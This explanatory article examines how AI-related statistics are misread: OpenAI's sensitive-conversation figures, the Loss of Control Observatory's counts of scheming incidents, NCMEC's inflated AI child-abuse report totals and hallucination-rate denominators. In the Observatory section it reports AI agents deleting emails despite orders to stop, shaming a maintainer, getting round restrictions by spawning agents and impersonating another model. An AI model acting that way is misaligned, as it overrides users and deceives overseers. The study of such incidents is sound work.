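| 630 replies in hard conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | Clinicians | 52% fewer undesired |
| More than 1,000 hard test conversations | The previous GPT-5 | Software | 91% compliant, up from 77% |

All three point to an improvement, which is somewhat reassuring because the methods differ. However, OpenAI chose the guidelines, the test conversations and the models to compare, and only the last row gives rates before and after. Readers therefore cannot tell whether undesired replies in everyday use fell from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

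The clinicians are the judges most independent of OpenAI's software, though they worked with the company. Across the three subjects they reviewed, pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between two models rather than create one. It would be a bigger concern if the clinicians knew which model had written each reply, and OpenAI did not state whether they did.

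The test scores are also easy to mistake for everyday failure rates. ABC7 News reported that OpenAI "admits" its tools fail to direct people to help such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. The 9% appears to come from the 91% in the table, which is the rate of compliance with all of OpenAI's guidelines in conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI warned that error rates on such tests are "not representative" of ordinary use. The data therefore don't support multiplying 9% by 1.2 million to conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people a week.

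OpenAI's next update on the subject, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), was harder to interpret. It gave no new estimate of how many users are affected. It reported that "safe-response performance" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had "improved by 50%", again on deliberately difficult tests, but gave no starting rate. A rise in safe replies from 60% to 90% would be a 50% improvement and cut failures by three-quarters, while a rise from 20% to 30% would also be a 50% improvement but cut failures by only an eighth, leaving unsafe replies in 70% of the tests.

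## The Loss of Control Observatory's incident counts

OpenAI could state its estimate as a share of users because it knows how many people use ChatGPT. Outsiders who count AI failures across many companies' products seldom have a denominator. The Loss of Control Observatory searches for posts on X about AI systems that deceive or disobey their users. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with money from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 the Observatory announced that it had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's total. Headlines included The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026).

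This does not show that AI systems became twice as likely to misbehave within a month, although a reader could take it that way. The Observatory's researchers had already explained in the spring why their data cannot show that.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, counted incidents that people posted about between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They began with 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They required the image or link so that other people could inspect the evidence, which was usually a screenshot of what the AI had written.

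A cheap language model then removed the clearly irrelevant posts. It was told to keep borderline cases, and it left 183,420 posts. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, scored each of these from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence for misbehaviour. It was told to be conservative and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. 895 posts, about 1 in 200, scored 5 or more. The researchers then merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

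"Scheming" here means covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer did not intend. The count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. In the highest-scoring incident, an AI agent (a system that takes actions instead of only answering questions) offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

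Most of the evidence was weaker than this. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert and was probably not an ordinary error. But the evidence could be partial, the behaviour minor or the post's credibility in some doubt. The total depends heavily on the decision to start counting at a score of 5.

| Lowest score that counts | Incidents |
|---|---|
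| 5 (the researchers' choice) | 698 |
| 6 | 182 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 |

Raising the bar by one point would have removed 516 incidents, almost three-quarters of the total.

The researchers checked Claude's scoring against that of two human experts on 52 posts. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, the highest of the nine models tested. This is good evidence that Claude applies the scale much as an expert would.

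The test on 52 posts is weaker evidence about the total. If Claude wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 1 in every 500 of the 183,420 posts, those errors would account for about 370 of the 895 that passed. A test on 52 posts would probably miss an error that rare, especially since the researchers had picked the posts to include examples of each behaviour. This is the same base-rate problem as in the suicide estimates.

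The incidents' name has also become more alarming. The paper called them "scheming-related incidents", but by August they were being called "loss-of-control incidents", although the definition in Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) closely matches the paper's. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had described an AI outside human control as one where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In one incident in Eastern Eye's story, an Australian gym member's agent took another member off the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place. This was unfair to the other member, but switching the agent off would have been easy.

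### What the 4.9-fold rise can show

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month of the study (12 October to 12 November) and 319 in the last (9 February to 12 March), 4.9 times as many. According to statistical tests, the rise was far larger than chance would produce.

A general increase in complaints about AI cannot account for most of the rise in incidents. The researchers compared the rise with two benchmarks. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from about 31,000 to 53,000, and posts that mentioned AI with some negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. If incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts, there would have been about 110 in the last month, not 319.

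The benchmarks leave other explanations open because neither measures how much people used AI agents. Somebody who asks a chatbot one question a day and somebody who runs ten agents overnight can each post one complaint, but the second person has given AI far more chances to misbehave. The number of incidents in the data is roughly the product of

- how many tasks people give to AI,
- how often it misbehaves per task, and
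- what share of the misbehaviour someone notices, posts and documents well enough to score 5.

The product grew 4.9-fold, and the data cannot show which of its parts grew. If people posted the same share of incidents throughout, the change in AI's behaviour depends entirely on the growth in use:

| If agent use grew | Incidents per use |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | rose about 2.5-fold |
| 4.9-fold | did not change |
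| 10-fold | fell by about half |

It is plausible that use grew rapidly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list the products released during the five months they studied, including OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, and several models built for agents. They accept that the increase could be due to wider adoption, more capable models, changed reporting habits or a greater tendency to misbehave.

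People may also be documenting a larger share of incidents well. The proportion of screened posts that scored 5 or more roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. The researchers say this may reflect more real scheming, or more attention to high-quality evidence of it. Agents could produce such evidence without behaving any worse than chatbots. A chatbot's lie is often hard to distinguish from a mistake, but when an agent deletes a folder it was told in writing to keep, there is a log that the user can photograph.

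### The case for counting anyway

Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that their method cannot measure how prone models are to scheme, because that would take "denominator data", meaning the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't. They also acknowledge that technology professionals are overrepresented among X's users and that some screenshots may be fakes. The more serious harms they found, such as deleted databases, could have come from an agent misunderstanding its instructions. Where the evidence is a model's written reasoning, that text may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

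The Observatory's researchers still think the counting is worthwhile, and their best argument rests on individual cases more than totals. Critics of laboratory tests for scheming complain that researchers contrive the situations, sometimes in ways that encourage bad behaviour. A single well-documented case from ordinary use shows that a behaviour also occurs outside the laboratory, however many people use AI. For example, the Observatory's researchers found agents that got round restrictions by creating other agents, and one that failed to start another company's model and then pretended to be it for seven hours. They also found behaviour that the experiments had not described, such as models wrongly concluding that a real conversation was a test.

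The Observatory compares its data with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator. Those reports are useful even though nobody can vouch for every one. The analogy works well for discovering new problems, since a few reports of an unexpected reaction can justify a study even if nobody knows how many people took the drug. But finding out how common the reaction is requires a count of users, which British officials were able to get for the contraceptive pill.

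Trends in aviation's near-miss reports, which the researchers also cite as a model, have been hard to interpret too. Oman Observer's *Airplane incidents have occurred at an alarming rate* describes an analysis of a NASA database of voluntary reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. Near misses in the database had more than doubled over a decade, but it was unclear whether flying had become more dangerous or people were reporting more. Safety investigators can learn from each report without knowing which explanation is right, but the doubling is of little help to a passenger deciding whether to fly.

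### July's record

The exact figures are in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a summary of the Observatory's August report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Comparing them with the figures in the spring paper changes the interpretation considerably.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
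| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The Observatory recorded nearly twice as many incidents in July as in June, but almost the same number as in February and March. The "doubling" was a return to the earlier level after a quiet June.

The record was set in the 30 days to 7 August. IT之家 gives the previous peak, in March, as 10.5 incidents a day. If that was also a 30-day average, it came to 315 incidents, 23 fewer than the new record. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. If incidents happened independently at a steady average of 315 per 30 days, about 95% of 30-day totals would fall between 280 and 350. Real incidents probably cluster around new products and viral stories, which would make the totals vary even more.

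Chance cannot explain the gap between June and July, though. AI systems may have behaved worse in July, people may have used them more, or users may have become more willing to post. Publicity about AI agents breaking into outside systems during laboratory tests could have made people more alert to misbehaviour. According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the Observatory stressed that its statistics depend on how widespread AI tools are and how willing users are to talk about problems.

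The Observatory may also have changed its method. Its definition of an incident appears to be the same as in the spring, but it is unclear whether it still uses the same search terms, scoring model and process for merging duplicates. These details matter a great deal because most incidents only just qualify. Scoring one point more strictly would have cut the spring total to about a quarter, and scoring slightly more generously could have raised it substantially. Until the Observatory clarifies this, even the comparison between July and late winter is uncertain.

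The period the running total covers is also unclear. IT之家 and Eastern Eye both present more than 1,600 incidents as the total for 2026. But the paper's count of 698 includes incidents from the last months of 2025, and neither outlet makes clear whether the larger figure does too.

Eastern Eye also reported that a growing proportion of incidents were rated as higher severity because of the degree of deception or misalignment. This proportion may be better evidence than the count, because if people use agents twice as much and post twice as many incidents, the total doubles but the proportion of severe ones stays the same. The proportion could still rise for other reasons, such as users no longer posting minor cases. Severity here refers to the AI's behavior rather than the damage it caused, and the Observatory stressed that most incidents caused no significant harm.

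Some of these qualifications disappeared as the story spread. PhoneArena told its readers that "UK regulators are calling for emergency measures", but the call came from researchers at the think tank. A learning page of the Royal Australian Air Force repeated the near-doubling and added that partial reporting on social media suggests the true scale is higher. The total probably is higher, since most people who see an AI misbehave never post about it, but this doesn't make the trend more reliable. If users post 1 incident in 100 one month and 1 in 50 the next, both counts are too low, and the second is double the first even if the AI misbehaves just as often.

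### Projecting the rise

Psychologists have mostly found that people underestimate exponential growth. In a 1975 paper, *Misperception of exponential growth*, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series in which each number was a roughly constant multiple of the one before. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct answer. An official who sees the first few months of a genuinely exponential rise in AI failures will therefore probably prepare for too few.

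An official who corrected for this bias in March would have overestimated the Observatory's later counts. Incidents had grown 4.9-fold in about four months. Another four months at that pace would have brought them to about 1,560 a month by late June, ten times what the Observatory recorded. A growth rate calculated from a first and last month doesn't establish that growth will continue at that rate.

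Growth can be harder to judge on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the number instead of adding to it, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, by Alessandro Romano and colleagues, reports a 2020 experiment in which Americans saw a chart of deaths on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. Of those who saw the ordinary scale, 84% correctly answered a basic question about the chart, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The choice may matter less for policy, because Semra Sevi and colleagues found in a Canadian experiment that year that the scale made no difference to support for confinement. But a monthly count that runs from 65 to 338 fits comfortably on an ordinary axis, so there is little reason to use a logarithmic one.

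### Other counters

The best-known incident counts differ so much in what they count that a policymaker who distrusts one can learn little by comparing it with the others.

| Counter | Where it looks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X | 1,664 incidents by 9 August 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Mostly news reports | Incident numbers up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 |
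| OECD monitor | News reports, sorted by software | About 18,100 incidents and hazards in October 2026 |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | No separate count |

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from every kind of AI. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported that the database gained 148 incidents from May through July. The Observatory recorded twice as many in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of their incidents, and suggest that journalists have little interest in technical failures with no victim. A deleted folder is much less likely to make the news than a deepfake of a celebrity. The two totals in the table are close only by coincidence.

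The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts far more events because its software searches the world's press and because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Some entries are odd. In early October 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as a hazard a speech in which the head of the investment company SoftBank warned about superintelligent AI. It also had two entries, dated a day apart, for a deepfake video of the same Indian actress in the same song.

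The OECD's monitor also recorded news coverage of the Observatory's July figures, which included 306 incidents, as another incident. The AI-generated explanation for the entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms. That seems inconsistent with the Observatory's statement that most cases did no significant harm.

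Unlike the Observatory, the OECD offers a denominator. It notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share is useful for judging whether the press has become more preoccupied with AI's failures, but it does not measure safety because it does not account for how much AI is used. If incidents doubled while coverage of AI tripled, the share would fall by a third.

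The fourth counter, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, adds no independent evidence about totals. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), it uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports into categories, so anyone who cites a rise in both is citing the same reports twice. The tracker can reveal changes in the mix of incidents. For example, MIT found that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of them.

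Such databases can rarely be checked against a fuller record, but self-driving cars in California are an exception, because the state requires companies to report to its Department of Motor Vehicles. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Abraham, Chen and colleagues borrowed an approach from epidemic surveillance. They divided the life of an AI hazard into six phases and tried to infer the current phase from the AI Incident Database alone. The results agreed with those from California's mandatory reports barely more than would be expected by chance (kappa = 0.062).

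Simon Mylius, who wrote the Observatory's paper with two co-authors, also co-wrote this one. He and his colleagues argue that incident counts mix the true rate of harm with the scale of deployment, delays in reporting and media attention. Experts who read the same data found shifts that did not show up in the statistics, which suggests that the individual reports contain more information than their totals.

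The result does not transfer directly to the Observatory, which looks at posts instead of news and has so far tried to measure a rise, not a phase. No equivalent of California's records exists for misbehaving agents, so nobody can run the same test on the Observatory's counts. Its researchers want governments to make AI companies monitor and report serious incidents. Companies can also see how many tasks their agents carry out, so they could report that missing exposure figure along with the incident count. Regulators would still need to check which companies were reporting, since a single company can account for most of a rise, as happened with reports of AI-related child abuse material.

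## The jump in AI-related child abuse reports

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline. US online platforms must by law report child sexual exploitation they know of to this system. NCMEC began counting reports connected with generative AI in 2023. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 of them for that year, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025.

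Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports while checking data it had gathered to train AI models. It said none of its reports concerned AI-generated images, and it later found that nearly all of them were false alarms. Many people, however, read the rise in reports as a surge in AI-generated abuse images.

### One box, several meanings

Companies report to NCMEC on a standard form with a single box marked "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed companies and NCMEC staff, explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for very different reasons. A company may have found an abuse image made by AI, caught a user asking for one or uploading a known abuse image, or found a known abuse image in its own training data. The form has a free-text field for explaining the reason, but many companies don't give one.

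Amazon ticked the box because of its training data. It compared images and videos from the public web with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, and set the matching loosely to avoid missing anything. It apparently sent the matches to NCMEC without having people check them first. In April 2026 Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of its 1,098,047 reports from 2025, or about 1 in 250, and that it had retracted the other 1,093,671.

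This is another example of the base-rate problem. Amazon scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 1,800 of them.

In March 2026 NCMEC published a breakdown of the other reports in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The table combines it with Amazon's count.

| What the 2025 reports were about | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1,098,047 (all but 4,376 retracted) |
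| Material that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI to an existing file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chats | 3,000+ |
| Unknown use of AI | 133,000+, later 200,000+ |

The rows below Amazon's originally added up to about 330,000, some 70,000 short of the total. By August 2026 NCMEC had raised the last row to more than 200,000, which closes the gap. AI's role is therefore unknown in about half of the 400,000 reports other than Amazon's.

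The row for generating or possessing AI-generated material has only 7,000 reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a broader figure of 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material, which is the sum of three rows. Four-fifths of those reports had no text prompt, which presumably makes it harder to tell what the user was trying to make.

Even without Amazon, the total may depend on a few companies. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), OpenAI filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, and the company reports uploads and requests as well as images. X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, filed more than 135,000 in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. It is unclear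 how many of these reports carried the AI mark, but a policy change at either company could alter the total substantially.

Changes in reporting have moved other CyberTipline figures too. Platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a 2024 law, the REPORT Act, made such reports mandatory. NCMEC said the law caused the rise, and it considers the new figure more realistic. Reports of all kinds fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Lauren Coffren, who heads NCMEC's exploited children division, told senators that part of the drop came from bundling duplicate reports (*Testimony of Lauren Coffren*, 2025). She attributed the rest to a few platforms reporting less and to encryption, which stops companies from seeing what their users send. She did not take the drop as a sign that children were safer.

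### Where the figure went

On 10 July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-generated material in six months, in an article that also ran as The Star's *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025). The article attributed 380,000 of them to Amazon. Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* (2025) repeated the figure and treated it as confirming a rise in AI-generated videos that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit, had found. But the IWF had counted videos it identified as AI-generated, while NCMEC had counted reports on which the sender had ticked a box for AI.

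Twelve days after the article, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill to encourage AI developers to screen their training data for abuse material. In *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), Cornyn cited the figure as evidence that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate". Such screening had produced most of the reports, so the figure would probably go up if the bill worked.

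NCMEC's first account did little to prevent the misreading. In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) compared 440,419 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 with 6,835 a year earlier. Amazon and OpenAI alone made about 455,000 reports, so the 440,419 cannot include all of them. The post linked the rise in trafficking reports to the new law but gave no such explanation for the rise in AI reports.

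In December Coffren gave the Senate Judiciary Committee the same total. She said the increase was "partially attributable" to a few AI companies that had begun screening for known material. But in a footnote she treated the volume they detected as a sign of how many offenders were using AI, even though Amazon's scan had not involved users.

Her percentage was also confusing. She put the 67,000 reports from 2024 beside the 440,419 from the first half of 2025 and called the change "a 6,343% increase". That is the increase from the 6,835 reports in the first half of 2024, which she did not mention. Compared with 67,000, the increase is 557%. About 60,000 of the 2024 reports came in the second half of that year, so the steep rise began well before 2025.

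Campaigners also used the half-year data. Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025) listed AI among several rising threats and told parents that much of the increase reflected the REPORT Act. That caveat was fair for trafficking and online enticement, which the Act covers, but the Act explains little of the AI figure.

### Four partial corrections

The public got the full explanation in instalments over nine months.

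| Date | Who | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2025 | The New York Times | The reports included attempts to create material |
| 29 January 2026 | Bloomberg | Most came from Amazon's training data, and none of Amazon's were of AI-generated material |
| 31 March 2026 | NCMEC | A breakdown of the reports from everyone else |
| 22 April 2026 | Amazon | 99.6% of its reports were false positives |

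Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes the first correction, which did not fix the main error. The version in The Star still described all 485,000 reports as AI-generated and had no correction.

Bloomberg's investigation, also published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), did the most to change the account of the jump. Amazon told Bloomberg that its loose matching produced "a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before. She asked why nobody had cleared this up sooner, given that reports from Amazon's AI division had risen from about 84 a day to more than 2,000. Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so the two organisations had plenty of contact.

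The old figure stayed in use even then. On 2 March 2026, Grassley (2026) wrote to NCMEC that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing", gave the example of predators altering innocent pictures of children, and then cited the figure of 440,419. A footnote to the letter cites Bloomberg's story. Grassley may have understood that most of the reports had nothing to do with altered pictures, but a reader would not have learned this from his letter.

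Psychologists call the lingering effect of corrected information the "continued influence effect". In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. They did so less often if the correction also gave them another cause, such as arson.

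The usual explanation is that people build a mental account of what happened, and a retraction with no alternative explanation leaves a gap in it. They may prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012) reviewed such experiments in *Misinformation and Its Correction* and concluded that a retraction at most halves how often people rely on the false information, even when they remember the retraction.

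Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies and found a much smaller remaining effect, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Corrections worked less well when the false information had come from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly and when the correction came late. All three were true of the NCMEC figure. Corrections worked better when they came from the original source, which is a reason to think NCMEC's breakdown in March mattered even though Bloomberg had been first. Most of these studies used invented stories or simple claims, so the effect may differ in size for a national statistic.

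The New York Times' correction in July did not give readers a new explanation for the rise. Bloomberg gave them a memorable one, that a single company, Amazon, had scanned its training data. Memorable explanations can still be partly wrong. Pfefferkorn and Techdirt at first described all of Amazon's reports as known abuse material, but Amazon's review later showed that hardly any of them were.

NCMEC has since changed the 2025 total on its web page from 1.5 million to "more than 400,000", without mentioning Amazon or the earlier figure. The page gives readers who remember the old total no reason to abandon it, and they may conclude that one of the two is a mistake. NCMEC's annual report is better because it keeps the 1.5 million and describes Amazon's share, though not the retractions. The research supports a correction such as: "Companies and the public filed 1.5 million AI-related reports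 in 2025, but Amazon withdrew 1.1 million of them, which were false alarms from a scan of its training data."

### How much AI-generated material there is

Some people who corrected the figure went too far the other way. Pfefferkorn wrote that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated abuse material. Techdirt concluded that the reported volume was apparently "really, really small", a phrase an NCMEC official had used for AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon. Two months later, NCMEC's breakdown put those reports at about 400,000. AI-related reports rose from 0.3% of all CyberTipline reports in 2024 to about 2% in 2025, even without Amazon's.

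The true rise may be steeper than sixfold. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If it marked those as AI-related too, they make up almost half of that year's 67,000 AI-related reports, and removing Amazon from both years would give an elevenfold rise, from about 36,000 to 400,000.

Measuring from 2023 gives a much larger increase. In November 2026 The Guardian reported a rise of 8,400% in two years, which matches the corrected data (from 4,700 reports to 400,000). But NCMEC added the option to mark files as AI-generated only in October 2023, so companies could not use it for most of the baseline year. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) also pointed out that a report is not the same as a victim or an image.

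The files are better evidence than the reports. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had labelled just over 11,000. The companies missed most of the AI-generated files, and they also put more than a million reports that did not involve AI-generated material in the AI category. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated material. The staff labels show that the problem is substantial, but NCMEC has not published them by year, so they can't be used to measure how fast it is growing.

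The IWF's figures do show growth, and they aren't affected by NCMEC's form or Amazon's false alarms. The IWF identified 1,286 AI-generated videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two a year earlier. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that it found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025. The 40% in the headline compares six months with twelve, and the monthly average was actually 2.8 times that of 2025. Some of this increase may come from the IWF searching harder or getting better at recognising AI-generated material.

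## Hallucination rates

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. "Hallucination rate" can refer to several different measures. Some researchers count false claims, others count false or flawed answers, and they divide by different totals.

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), presents hallucination rates from two tests side by side. In a test by the company Vectara, which counts how often models add false information when they summarise documents, the rates of 15 top models ranged from 1.8% to 5.4%. In AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the rates of 26 leading models ranged from 22% to 94%. Stanford HAI warned that the two scales are not comparable, but it listed the 22% to 94% range among the chapter's highlights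 without explaining what these were percentages of.

### Wrong answers out of what

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on 42 topics with 6,000 questions meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers. One requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models cannot search the web and are told that declining to answer is better than giving a wrong answer. Another AI model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

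The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. Correct answers are left out of the denominator, which can make a good model look terrible. Here are two invented models:

| Out of 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong | 180 | 200 |
| Declined | 20 | 600 |
| Hallucination rate | 180 of 200 (90%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
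| Wrong when it gives an answer | 180 of 980 (18%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

Model A has a much higher hallucination rate, but it gives fewer wrong answers, and its answers are much more likely to be correct.

The rate can even rise when a model improves. If Model B learned the answers to the 600 questions it now declines, it would get 800 right and still get 200 wrong, and its rate would rise from 25% to 100%. Stanford HAI's comment that a lower rate implies a model is "more knowledgeable or better at knowing when it is unsure" is therefore only partly right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Artificial Analysis found larger models tend to get more answers right but do not tend to have lower hallucination rates.

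Real models have swapped places in the same way. The AI Index reported a hallucination rate of 92% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and Jackson and colleagues reported 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on its "high" setting. But Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3 Flash answered 54% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 only 39%. Gemini therefore gave wrong answers to about 42% of all the questions, and GPT-5 to about 49%.

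### What the rate is good for

Most tests of knowledge count only right answers, so a model can raise its score by guessing and loses nothing when it is wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this gives laboratories a reason to train models to attempt every question. The hallucination rate measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer. This matters a lot to anyone building a system that can look things up, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can run a search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%, may suit such systems.

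On its own, though, the rate is easy to game. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an OpenAI paper, points out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, so its hallucination rate would be 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore ranks models by a net score, the percentage of all questions they get right minus the percentage they get wrong. Model A would score 62 and Model B would score 0. The net score is a better summary, but a model that declined every question would also score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper.

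The next table compares two models from that paper with two from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. The last column excludes partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong when it gives an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about 56% |
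| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | about 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | about 7% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's because Haiku answered far fewer questions. When either model did answer, it was wrong slightly more than half the time.

Models have improved a lot since then, probably by more than the table shows, because the 2026 version leaves out questions that had become too easy. The lowest rate is now 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Which of the two 2026 models in the table is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more right than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong. A researcher who checks every answer might prefer Fable, while someone who acts on answers without checking them should prefer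 Carbon.

### How the rate was reported

Some journalists described the figure correctly. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained that the model nearly always bluffs when asked something it doesn't know. VICE's *Google’s Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* said that the 91% rate then circulating was not the percentage of answers that were wrong.

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave the wrong denominator for the hallucination rate, defining it as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". It reported that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. If both were percentages of all answers, they would add up to 142%.

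MyBusinessFuture, a business site, reported that even the best model in the AI Index was wrong in "roughly one out of five responses". That model's 22% rate was calculated without counting its correct responses, so the share of all its responses that were wrong was lower. The questions were also chosen to be hard, so even that lower share wouldn't show how often the model errs in everyday use.

Stanford HAI caused a different confusion by presenting results from two tests together. Its highlight opens with the claim that AI models "struggle to tell the difference between knowledge and belief", then gives the range of 22% to 94% and says the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.2% to 64.4%. The drop comes from KaBLE, which tests how models handle false beliefs, including the user's own. The range comes from a separate test of 26 models, which did not include GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1, the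 only two models the highlight names. The United Nations University then presented all the numbers as results of one test of knowledge and belief.

### Claims, responses and "significant issues"

In 2025, OpenAI used two other denominators, factual claims and responses, to compare GPT-5 with older models on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. For o3, an earlier model, 12.7% of factual claims were wrong, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major wrong claim. For the "thinking" version of GPT-5, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. OpenAI could accurately have advertised this improvement as a fall of 65%, based on claims, or 78%, based on responses.

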